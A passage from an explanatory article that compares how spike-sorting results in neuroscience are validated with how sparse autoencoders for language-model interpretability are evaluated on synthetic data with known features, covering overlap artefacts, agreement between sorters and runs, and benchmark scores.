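where $a_1(t)$ and $a_2(t)$ are the probabilities that each neuron fires again a time $t$ after one of its own spikes. During the refractory period both are zero, so $c = p_1/(1-p_1)$. At long delays they equal $p_1$ and $p_2$, so $c = p_1(1-p_2)$. The ratio of the false peak to the baseline is therefore

$$\frac{1}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

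If both neurons fire 60 times a second, each $p$ is 0.06 and the peak is 13% above the baseline, even though the neurons fire independently.

Real sorters can lose overlapping spikes over more than one bin, which makes the peak larger. Bar-Gad and colleagues calculated the peak's size for typical firing rates in three brain areas, using assumptions about how many overlapping spikes a sorter loses when it runs during the recording or afterwards.

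| Brain area | Observed spikes per second | False peak, sorting during the recording | False peak, sorting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globus pallidus | 60 | 71% | 35% |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 25 | 19% | 12% |
| Cortex | 5 | 3% | 2% |

In recordings from the globus pallidus of monkeys, more than 95% of pairs of neurons on different electrodes had flat cross-correlograms. Pairs on the same electrode typically had a dip at zero and then a narrow peak about as long as the refractory period. Removing the overlapping spikes of simulated independent neurons produced the same pattern. Real neighbours may interact more than distant neurons do, so comparing same-electrode and different-electrode pairs would be weaker evidence on its own, but the simulations show that interaction isn't needed to explain the difference.

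The effect can also create a false trough lasting for seconds. Some neurons in the globus pallidus alternate between rapid firing and pauses of up to three seconds. If a spike from neuron 2 is detected because neuron 1 was silent, neuron 1 is more likely to be in a pause and will probably fire less over the next second or so, which makes the two neurons appear to inhibit each other.

A neuron whose spikes are too small to sort has no unit of its own, but it can still interfere with the spikes of two larger neighbours and create a false correlation between them. In another simulation, a neuron that fired at random appeared to have a faint rhythm because its neighbour fired rhythmically at 80 cycles a second.

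The low figures for cortex apply to average firing rates. Cortical neurons can briefly exceed 100 spikes a second, and neighbouring neurons are often active together, so the error may be much larger during the responses experimenters want to study. *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* (2021) warns of artificial correlations where neurons fire fast and in synchrony, and adds that modern recordings are too large to check easily by hand.

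Some sorters reduce the problem. In *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, errors in the cross-correlogram exceeded 50% at short delays for HDSort, HerdingSpikes and IronClust, but Kilosort, SpyKING CIRCUS and Tridesclous estimated these correlations much better. IronClust was among the leaders in SpikeForest, so a sorter that ranks well overall may still be unsuitable for studying synchrony.

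Sorting errors unrelated to overlaps can also hide synchrony. If a sorter misses 20% of each neuron's spikes at random, only 64% of their coincidences remain, because finding a coincidence requires both spikes. Pazienti (2007), in *Manipulations of spike trains and their impact on synchrony analysis*, calculated how missed and false spikes affect statistical tests for synchrony. In most cases both made synchrony look weaker than it was, and missed spikes had the larger effect. Keeping only the spikes that clearly belong to a unit can therefore make a synchrony study less accurate, even though it reduces the unit's contamination.

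### Analyses that work without sorting

Some researchers avoid these errors by skipping sorting and counting every threshold crossing on each electrode, whichever neuron caused it. Many brain-machine interfaces, which translate brain activity into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm, work this way because sorting improves their performance only slightly.

Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting*, argue that the same approach is good enough for many scientific questions about whole populations. Their argument starts from the fact that neurons in an area such as motor cortex don't vary independently. Their activity during simple movements mostly follows a small number of shared patterns, typically 8 to 12. If $x$ is the list of all the neurons' firing rates, the electrodes measure

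$$y = A x,$$

where $A$ describes how strongly each neuron contributes to each electrode's count. With enough electrodes, these sums preserve the distances between different states of the population, so researchers can follow how its activity changes without knowing what each neuron did.

This fails if neurons on the same electrode respond in opposite ways. If one neuron's rate is $10 + m$ and the other's is $10 - m$, their sum is always 20 and the signal $m$ disappears. In simulations with six neurons on each of 200 channels, mixing neurons caused little distortion when their responses were unrelated, but a lot when their responses were opposed. The team did not find such opposition among neighbouring neurons in their recordings from monkeys.

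They then repeated the analyses of three studies of monkeys' arm movements, using threshold crossings instead of sorted units.

| Original finding | With sorted units | With threshold crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex can skip its usual preparatory state when the monkey has no time to prepare | Supported | Supported |
| Population activity rotates during a reach | Best plane of rotation captures 23% of the variance | 21 to 23%, depending on the threshold |
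| Preparatory activity stays mostly in patterns that don't drive the muscles | 5.6 times as much variance in those patterns as in the ones that do | 1.9 to 3.8 times as much, depending on the threshold |

The first two results held up well. The third was statistically significant only at the lowest of three thresholds, with a p-value of 0.048, compared with 0.021 for sorted units. At the other two, the p-values were 0.27 and 0.55. Trautmann and colleagues attribute this to having too few channels. A later experiment of a different kind supports the original finding, but the reanalysis alone is weak evidence for it.

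For the first study, the team also tried using only the threshold crossings that the original researchers had discarded in sorting. The population's activity followed a similar path, so these spikes carried much the same information as the sorted ones. Threshold crossings include spikes from faint neurons that a sorter would leave out, which may help explain why ignoring neurons' identities did little harm here, while the sorting biases in the model of Laquitaine and colleagues were harmful.

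Another approach keeps the shape of each spike without assigning it to a neuron. *Assessing the Information Content of Individual Spikes in Population-Level Models* (2025) compares this "clusterless" method with ordinary sorting for estimating position from neural activity. The clusterless model estimates how likely each position is given a spike's waveform, rather than how often each unit fires at a given position. Its estimates were better even when both methods used the same spikes, which suggests that assigning each spike to a unit loses information. Including the spikes that sorting had discarded recovered more information.

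These methods work for questions about what a population represents or how its activity changes over time. Researchers still have to separate the neurons to learn how many respond to a stimulus, how often a typical neuron fires, or whether two neighbours are connected. The evidence from Trautmann and colleagues also comes only from motor cortex during a few well-practised movements, where activity is unusually simple. Skipping sorting doesn't recover the lost coincidences either, because two spikes that overlap on an electrode usually produce only one threshold crossing.

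## Agreement between sorters and repeated runs

Experimenters who do need to separate neurons can sort a recording more than once and compare the results. They can rerun one sorter, run several different ones, or have several people sort it. These comparisons don't require knowing the true spike times, but recordings where those times are known show how far to trust each comparison.

Suppose two units represent the same neuron with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $a_{12}$ is their agreement with each other, computed by the same formula. Apart from small effects of the matching window,

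$$1-a_{12} \le (1-a_1)+(1-a_2).$$

If two units matched to the same neuron both have an accuracy of 0.9, their agreement must be at least 0.8. If their agreement is only 0.5, at least one of them has an accuracy of 0.75 or less. Disagreement therefore proves that at least one unit contains errors, but even identical units can both be wrong in the same way.

### Rerunning a sorter on altered data

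Barnett, Magland and Greengard (2016), in *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information*, developed six ways to measure a unit's stability. Each runs the sorter at least twice, pairs up the units from the two runs, and scores each pair:

$$f = \frac{2\,n_{\text{match}}}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of spikes in the two units. This score is more generous than accuracy: an $f$ of 0.80 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.67.

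The simplest scheme reruns the sorter on the same data with a different random seed. The team tried it on 6,901 spikes from rat motor cortex, using *k*-means, a clustering algorithm that starts from random cluster centres and requires the user to set the number of clusters. With one random start per run, the stability of the eight units ranged from 63% to 95%. When each run kept the best of 100 starts, all eight scored 100%. The sorter had become practically deterministic, so rerunning it could no longer reveal anything. (SAEs, which also start from random values, can still differ between training runs.)

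The second scheme, cross-validation, divides the spikes at random into three parts. The sorter learns one set of units from the first part and another from the second, and the score measures how well the two sets agree on the third.

To test whether cross-validation would expose a known error, Barnett and colleagues took three well-separated clusters and set the sorter to find four. It split the largest cluster in two. That cluster scored only 70% against the correct clusters, but cross-validation gave its two halves stabilities of 86% and 88%. With 100 times as many spikes, the split was just as wrong, but the stabilities rose to 98% and 99% because the sorter put the false boundary in nearly the same place every time.

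A round cluster can be cut equally well in any direction, so *k*-means may divide it differently on each run. It tends to cut a long cluster across its longest axis every time. It could therefore easily split the stretched cluster of a bursting neuron in a way that looks stable. The same problem can arise with other kinds of data. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes stability as a popular way to choose the number of clusters, but *Selecting the Number of Clusters $K$ with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) warns that stability can depend solely on properties of the data such as symmetry.

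Two further schemes alter the spikes themselves. If $x_j$ is a spike's waveform and $w$ is the average waveform of its unit, the altered spikes are

$$\tilde x_j = x_j + \gamma\,(x_{j'} - w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde x_j = 2w - x_j.$$

The first, self-blurring, adds to each spike the noise, scaled by $\gamma$, of another randomly chosen spike $j'$ from the same unit. The second, noise reversal, flips the sign of each spike's own noise. Both push spikes across a boundary that runs through a dense part of a cluster, and they still exposed the false split in the larger data set.

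| Scheme | Stability of the two false halves, 1,584 spikes | With 158,400 spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 86% and 88% | 98% and 99% |
| Self-blurring ($\gamma=1$) | 73% and 78% | 77% and 79% |
| Noise reversal | 88% and 89% | 89% and 90% |

Each scheme needs its own scale for judging scores. A Gaussian cluster wrongly split down the middle still scores 89% under noise reversal and 82% under self-blurring. Self-blurring separates good units from bad more clearly, but it also increases the noise, so it can make a sound unit look unstable.

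The last two schemes work on whole recordings, so they can test how a sorter handles overlapping spikes. One rebuilds the recording from the sorter's units and reverses what is left over. The other, spike addition, adds copies of each unit's average waveform at random times, at a quarter of the unit's firing rate, and sorts again. Unlike most hybrid recordings, this tests every unit the sorter found, among its actual neighbours. The score can be negative if the added spikes disrupt the sorting of the original ones.

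The sorter was set to find ten units in two minutes of recording from a monkey's retina. The five units with the largest waveforms scored above 90% on both tests. They also had clean refractory gaps, which neither test had used. Another unit scored 7% under noise reversal because the sorter did not find it in the second run and split a different unit instead.

### Stability against true accuracy

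To compare stability with accuracy, Barnett and colleagues simulated recordings using the ten waveforms found in the retina. The neurons fired at random, their spikes varied in size by about 20%, and the noise was Gaussian. The team measured accuracy with the same score $f$, using the true spikes in place of a second run, and averaged the results over many simulations.

Both stability and accuracy were close to 100% for the five neurons with the largest waveforms. None of the other five was accurate but unstable. Stability was also a better guide to accuracy than spike size, which was a poor guide for neurons with peaks below 180 microvolts. But one neuron was quite stable on both tests and only 80% accurate. Barnett and colleagues conclude that stability is an approximate upper limit on average accuracy. The average matters because a single run could be right by luck. The sorter found one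 of the neurons almost perfectly in some runs and missed it in others.

These simulations favoured the method because the sorter was given the correct number of neurons, the tissue did not move, and the noise was symmetrical, as noise reversal assumes. However, when the team set the sorter to find only four units in the rat recording, all four were very stable, although the same spikes contained more than four distinct waveforms.

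Adding spikes back would probably not expose such a merge either, because the added spikes are copies of the merged unit's average waveform and the sorter will most likely assign them to that unit. A hybrid recording avoids this problem because its added spikes come from a source that the sorter did not define.

### Building units from many runs

Fournier and colleagues, whose hybrid recordings from turtle cortex were described earlier, used disagreement between runs to do the sorting itself. Their program sorts the spikes 100 times from different random starts, each time into more clusters than there are likely to be neurons. It then counts how often each pair of spikes lands in the same cluster. Spikes that nearly always stay together form core clusters, and the program joins core clusters whose confusion rate across runs exceeds 15%. A person can then merge units that still look split.

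The team tested this consensus method on paired recordings. In the main example, a tetrode recording from rat hippocampus, the method missed 1.7% of the known neuron's spikes and included no false ones. It also separated the neuron from a small neighbouring unit with a very similar waveform, which a model based on Gaussian clusters failed to do correctly. In a recording from a slab of turtle cortex, the method made no errors on the known neuron. For most neurons, it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true spike times.

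A single, carefully optimised run of *k*-means was about as accurate as the consensus method, but the consensus method split neurons less often and also estimated each unit's errors. Across the test recordings, the estimated and true error rates had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was higher for false spikes (0.86) than for missed ones (0.56). Some of these recordings contained eight copies of the same neuron, so the results come from fewer distinct neurons than the number of data points suggests.

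The estimate was too low for the two hybrid units with true error rates of about 40%. It came out at 29% and 23%, which was still high enough for the team to reject both units. Fournier and colleagues explain that the estimate compares spikes in different clusters, so two neurons that the program has merged into one cluster will look well isolated if no other cluster is close.

### Agreement between different sorters

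Using a second sorter changes at least some of the assumptions that rerunning the first one keeps fixed. Buccino and colleagues ran six sorters on 15 minutes of a Neuropixels recording from a mouse in their 2020 study of SpikeInterface. The number of units ranged from 187 for Tridesclous to 628 for SpyKING CIRCUS. The team counted two units as the same if their agreement score was at least 0.5. Of 2,031 units in total, all six sorters found 33, and at least two sorters found 263.

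The total of 2,031 counts a neuron once for every sorter that found it, so the 33 shared units account for 198 of it, or about 10%, which is still very low. The sorters disagreed to a similar extent on two other recordings, one from a different laboratory's Neuropixels probe and one from a retina.

Some of the disagreement between sorters may come from the matching rule. *RT-Sort*, a paper on a newer sorter, suggests that false spikes can prevent two units from matching even when both follow the same neuron. If two sorters each find all 1,000 spikes of a neuron but add 600 different false ones, their units share only 1,000 of 2,200 distinct spikes. This agreement of 0.45 is too low for a match, so the comparison lists them as two unrelated units.

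Buccino and colleagues used their simulated recording of 250 neurons to find out which units were real. All six sorters found the same 139 units, more than half the number of neurons, so the simulation was probably much easier to sort than the mouse recording. Nearly all the false positive units appeared in only one sorter's output. For example, other sorters found only four of Kilosort2's false positives.

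This doesn't mean that nearly all single-sorter units are false, because a sorter may also be the only one to find a difficult neuron. When the team checked Kilosort2 against IronClust alone, which was the best pair of sorters, they correctly identified 96% of false units and 95% of real ones. If those rates apply to Kilosort2's 147 false positives and 245 well-detected units, the check would reject about 141 false units and 12 real ones. As a rough estimate, then, about 92% of the rejected units would be false. In general, with fewer than four sorters, the rule wrongly rejected a significant share of real units.

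Keeping only shared units rejects some real units and favours the neurons that are easiest to sort, because neurons with large spikes had the most agreement. The simulation also provides little evidence about merges, because a unit that combines two neurons usually matches at least one of them too closely to count as a false positive.

Checking for agreement between sorters has since become part of ordinary practice. *Deltas’ and spindles’ cross-area synchronization and ripple subtypes*, a study of sleep, kept only neurons that at least two of six sorters had found, and an experienced user then checked them. For tetrodes where the sorters agreed on no neurons, the researchers used MountainSort4's output alone.

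### People as judges

On real recordings, researchers often judge agreement between sorters by asking whether people would keep the units that more than one sorter found. In *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings*, De Preter, Leimer and colleagues (2024) ran five sorters on six recordings from rats, removed units that failed basic quality limits, and inspected the rest by hand.

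| Units found by | Number | Kept after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| All five sorters | 69 | 75% |
| At least two sorters | 184 | 74% |
| One sorter only | 487 | 22% |

Support from a second sorter made a large difference, but support from all five added almost nothing more. A quarter of the units that all five sorters found still failed inspection, which also removed duplicates and units that disappeared partway through the recording. But a strict agreement rule would have discarded 108 of the 248 units that passed inspection, because only one sorter found each of them.

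These percentages measure agreement with people, who also disagree with one another. Two experts who corrected Kilosort2's output for Buccino and colleagues agreed on 226 of 351 units, or 64%. Both started from the same output, so their judgments were not fully independent. Experts also disagreed about complex spikes, a distinctive signal from Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. In *CUSP*, any two of three experts agreed on about 74% of them, and all three agreed on 69%.

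In the 2000 study by Harris and colleagues, operators' errors on tetrode recordings varied widely. Wood, Black and colleagues (2004), in *On the Variability of Manual Spike Sorting*, compared sorters on recordings from electrode arrays implanted in monkeys. Five experienced people from one laboratory sorted 20 real channels. They agreed on the number of neurons in only a quarter of the channels, mostly those with no neural activity or with very clearly separated spikes. One person found 18 units in total and another found 35. One of the five had also sorted the channels a month earlier, and the second time found 12% more units but 8% fewer spikes.

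The same people also sorted five synthetic channels, each with one neuron and realistic noise. They averaged 23% false spikes and 30% missed ones, and all five people tended to divide the single neuron into several units. A majority vote would not have corrected this error, because they all made it. But the test may exaggerate the error, because Wood and colleagues modelled each synthetic neuron on a unit that one of the experts had sorted. If that unit contained two real neurons, the synthetic neuron would have varied more than a single neuron does.

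For this reason Magland and colleagues stress that SpikeForest's manually sorted recordings have no ground truth. If all three people who sorted them merged two neurons, a sorter that separated those neurons correctly would lose points. The results suggest that the difference between manual sorting and ground truth matters, because Klusta, an older sorter that did poorly on most of SpikeForest's recordings, recovered more units with an accuracy above 0.8 on the manually sorted set than any other sorter.

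The same limitation applies to SpikeCleaner, whose thresholds Zutshi and colleagues chose to match two experts' labels. Its 97% accuracy against expert labels is good evidence that it can replace much of the experts' work, but not that their labels were correct.

### When every method makes the same merge

Suppose neuron A fires 1,000 times and neuron B fires 600 times, never together. Their spikes have the same height on every contact but differ in width. Three sorters use only spike height, so they merge the two neurons. Each also misses a random 2% of the spikes. A fourth sorter uses the whole waveform and separates A from B, but misses spikes at the same rate.

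| Unit | Agreement with a merged unit | True accuracy | Kept if two sorters must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged unit, from each of the first three sorters | 0.96 | 0.62 for A, 0.37 for B | Yes |
| Fourth sorter's unit for A | 0.60 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Fourth sorter's unit for B | 0.36 | 0.98 | No |

The rule keeps the merge and rejects a nearly perfect unit for B. Rerunning any of the first three sorters a hundred times would give the same merge, and adding a fifth sorter that used only spike height would increase the agreement on it.

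The number of sorters that agree matters less than how independent their errors are. If three sorters each merged a given kind of pair of neurons 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would do so in 0.8% of cases, compared with 20% if they merged for the same reason. Real sorters lie somewhere in between. Of the six that Buccino and colleagues compared, four match templates, and the other two cluster spikes by density and estimated location. All six also receive the same recording, so if two neurons look identical on every contact, no choice of sorters will separate them.

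Comparing sorters that use different methods is therefore a better check than comparing several versions of one method. Researchers can also use simulated or hybrid recordings to measure how often two sorters make the same merge before relying on agreement between them. Buccino and colleagues suggest saving labour by inspecting only the units with low agreement. In the example, a person would then inspect the correct unit for B but not the merged unit, which has an agreement of 0.96.

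## Testing sparse autoencoders on data with known features

In spike sorting, only a simulated recording lets researchers check every unit that a sorter reports. SAE researchers can build an equivalent dataset. They choose a set of feature directions, decide which features are active in each sample and how strongly, and add the active directions to make a vector that stands in for a network's activations. They then train an SAE on millions of these vectors, without giving it the directions, and compare its latents with the features they put in.

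Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a simple version:

$$x = \sum_{i} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. The designer has to choose the number of features and dimensions, how often each feature is active, and which features occur together. People who simulate brain recordings face similar choices, but they can at least measure the spike shapes and firing rates of some real neurons. Nobody has a confirmed list of a language model's features to measure.

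### Scores with and without the true features

| Score | What it measures | Needs the true features? |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces | No |
| Sparsity (L0) | Average number of active latents per sample | No |
| Automated interpretability | How well one language model can predict when a latent is active, using another model's description of it | No |
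| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that sees only a few latents recognises a concept, such as a text's language | No, but needs labelled texts |
| Causal editing | Whether changing some latents alters one fact in the model's output and leaves others alone | No, but needs labelled facts |
| Matched cosine similarity | How closely the latents' directions match the features' directions | Yes |
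| F1 of latent activity | How well the times when a latent is active match the times when its feature is active | Yes |

Researchers usually take the scores for real models from SAEBench, a public suite of eight evaluations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who built it, say the core difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure an SAE's quality.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues find the closest latent for each true feature and count the feature as recovered if the similarity exceeds 0.8. This is a free best match, like the one SpikeForest uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents and features one to one, then average the similarity over the pairs:

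$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and $d_j$ the direction of latent $j$, with all directions scaled to length 1. In their benchmark, $L$ is 4,096 and $N$ is 16,384, so 12,288 features have no latent and don't affect the score. A benchmark that leaves out neurons without a unit hides missed neurons in the same way.

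An average score of 0.5 could mean that the SAE half-learned every feature, or that it learned some perfectly and others not at all. In an online discussion of early tests on toy data, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey agreed that seeing the whole distribution of scores would be useful.

F1 combines precision and recall as Barnett and colleagues' stability score does. An F1 of 0.88 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.79, just below the usual pass mark for sorters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also calculate uniqueness. They match each latent to its best feature, then divide the number of different features matched by the number of latents. Low uniqueness means that many latents share a feature, much as redundant units share a neuron.

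### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features at random in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per sample, to match the data.

The tests covered four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents in every sample. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so some samples can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the data without the latents outside it.

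| How often features are active | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | About 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Some much more often than others | About 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7 to 9% |

In the second setting, the most common feature was active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. The SAEs recovered almost only the common features. Similarly, in the simulations of Pedreira and colleagues, operators most often missed the neurons that rarely fired.

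The percentages depend heavily on how many rare features the designer includes, because adding more very rare features would lower the recovery rate even if the SAE learned exactly the same directions. If the recovered 8% were the most common features, they would account for about 55% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. For someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, the percentage of features recovered may still be more relevant than the share of activity they account for.

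Rare features can't explain the failure in the first setting, where all features were equally common. A more likely reason is that the feature directions are crowded together and overlap. Even if an encoder had the correct directions and measured each feature by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction, roughly 50 or more inactive features would appear at least as active as a typical active one. The same rough calculation for SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, gives practically none.

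The difference comes mainly from the number of dimensions, which is 100 in one test and 768 in the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that overlap between random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions but grows very slowly with the number of features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in practical SAEs, but with only 100 dimensions, that ratio produces more overlap than in a real language model with thousands. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlations may have that effect, but more dimensions would make the test easier.

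TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other SAEs therefore failed because of their method or training, even if the test was unusually hard.

An explained variance of 0.67 is also not very good for this data, because the vectors contain no noise and the correct directions and strengths would explain all of the variance. A researcher who knew this would see that something was wrong. On a real network, nobody knows how much variance an SAE should be able to explain, so researchers could mistake the same score for a success.

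### Random parts in a real model's SAE

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores are enough to identify a bad SAE on a real model, Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds their directions. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three baselines in which some of these parts stayed random. In the first, the directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and only its thresholds and the decoder were trained.

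The table gives their results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE with near-random directions scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

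The team concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every score. Among the baselines, the fully random directions do best on one-latent probing, and the near-random directions do best on reconstruction and editing. Across two language models and several settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Because each SAE had only three training runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are equally good.

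The "near random" directions also have more freedom than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a negligible chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

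When they tightened the limit to 0.95, a latent could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but one-latent probing still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. These SAEs may still have learned something about real features, but the probing and editing scores barely changed when the latents had to point mostly in other directions. This supports the team's main point that an SAE can score well without having the right directions.

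The causal editing score averages two results, whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. These scores may be close only because none of the edits worked.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that randomised the weights of transformer language models instead of those of the SAE. The latents of SAEs trained on these models were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and other SAE quality scores were broadly similar too.

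A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. A random network still receives real text, so a latent that responds to a particular word can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the network has learned.

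Short training may explain some of the baselines' success. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved by then. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between the directions of SAEs trained from different random starts kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random directions.

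*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar pattern. With limited computing time, agreement between runs stayed within 1.5% of the random level, even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training raised agreement between directions, but agreement between the latents' activity lagged behind. Longer training might therefore widen the gap between trained SAEs and the baselines. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the directions are right, as the stable false splits in spike sorting showed.

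Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. Researchers still use and develop them, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool. An SAE can help researchers find leads to check in other ways, even if many of its directions don't match real features.

### A testbed with hierarchy and correlation

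Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be closer to a real language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature can have four children that represent more specific features, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and children of the same parent exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. A child's activity also gets stronger when its parent's does. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

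The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

Hierarchical features can lead an SAE to learn the wrong latents. Suppose a "dog" feature is active in 1,000 samples, and a "golden retriever" feature is active in 300 of them. A correct SAE uses two active latents for each of those 300 samples. An SAE could reconstruct these samples equally well with only one if its retriever latent represented the sum of both features and its dog latent stayed inactive for these samples.

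If the two features are at right angles and equally strong, the two latents would score as follows.

| Latent | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Golden retriever | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dog latent has the right direction but is inactive on every golden retriever, while the retriever latent is active at the right times but has the wrong direction. Researchers call this feature absorption. Neither score alone would reveal both errors. The closest counterpart in spike sorting may be the unit from Harris and colleagues' study that lacked the late spikes of each burst, because the omissions in both cases depend systematically on context.

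Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also discuss feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent, much as a sorter merges units. When they strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose for most SAEs and F1 fell slightly, as we would expect from more mixing. But they report average scores, not counts of mixed latents, so we can't calculate a merge rate to compare with a sorter's. We also can't calculate a rate for feature splitting, in which several specific latents divide one general feature between them. Low uniqueness could be a sign of splitting, but even a latent that resembles no feature is assigned a best match, so we can't count splits from uniqueness alone.

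Five types of SAE were trained, with average numbers of active latents from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an average cosine similarity of 0.78, but they reconstructed their inputs poorly. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, much as widening a cluster boundary does in spike sorting.

For comparison, the team trained simple classifiers on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features, which gave an average F1 of 0.974. This score serves the same purpose as the best ellipsoid error rate of Harris and colleagues. It shows that the vectors contained enough information to detect the features much more accurately than the SAEs did.

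*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for the source of such errors. It trains several SAEs on the same noiseless synthetic data from different random starts, then gives each SAE's learned directions to a separate algorithm that calculates which latents should be active. This separates problems in the directions from problems in the encoder, just as researchers tested template matching on its own by giving it the true templates.

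The Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more. The other SAEs' explained variance fell, but the Matching Pursuit SAE's rose, even though its cosine similarity and F1 fell. After each selection, this SAE adds the latent that best fits the remaining part of the input, so it can use accidental overlaps to improve the fit. A researcher who judged it by reconstruction would have concluded that it handled overlapping features better.

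Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the SAEs' imperfect scores must be due to the SAEs themselves, because the features in this data really are linear directions. This is persuasive for F1, given how well the classifiers did, but less so for cosine similarity, because some mixing may be unavoidable with 4,096 latents and 16,384 features. In a comment on Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), the author reports that a decoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the true feature activity, reached a similarity of only about 0.87. The Matryoshka SAE's 0.78 was therefore closer to the practical limit than it looks.

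Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction when the team changed the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy, and how often features were active. When the strength of each feature's activity varied a lot, the oldest and simplest type of SAE instead had the best cosine similarity, although every type's F1 fell. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a language model, so this test can't show which SAE would find the most accurate directions there.

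How the SAEs are trained and scored may matter as much as the features. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, its average similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test. The two teams calculated similarity differently, so we can't compare their numbers directly. But Matryoshka also scored below BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which it beat in the original study.

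Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the benchmark by noting that it reproduces several patterns from real language models, including the strong latents and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs and the advantage of supervised classifiers. This makes the results more credible, but different causes can produce the same pattern, and the team acknowledges that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

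### Which common scores track the truth

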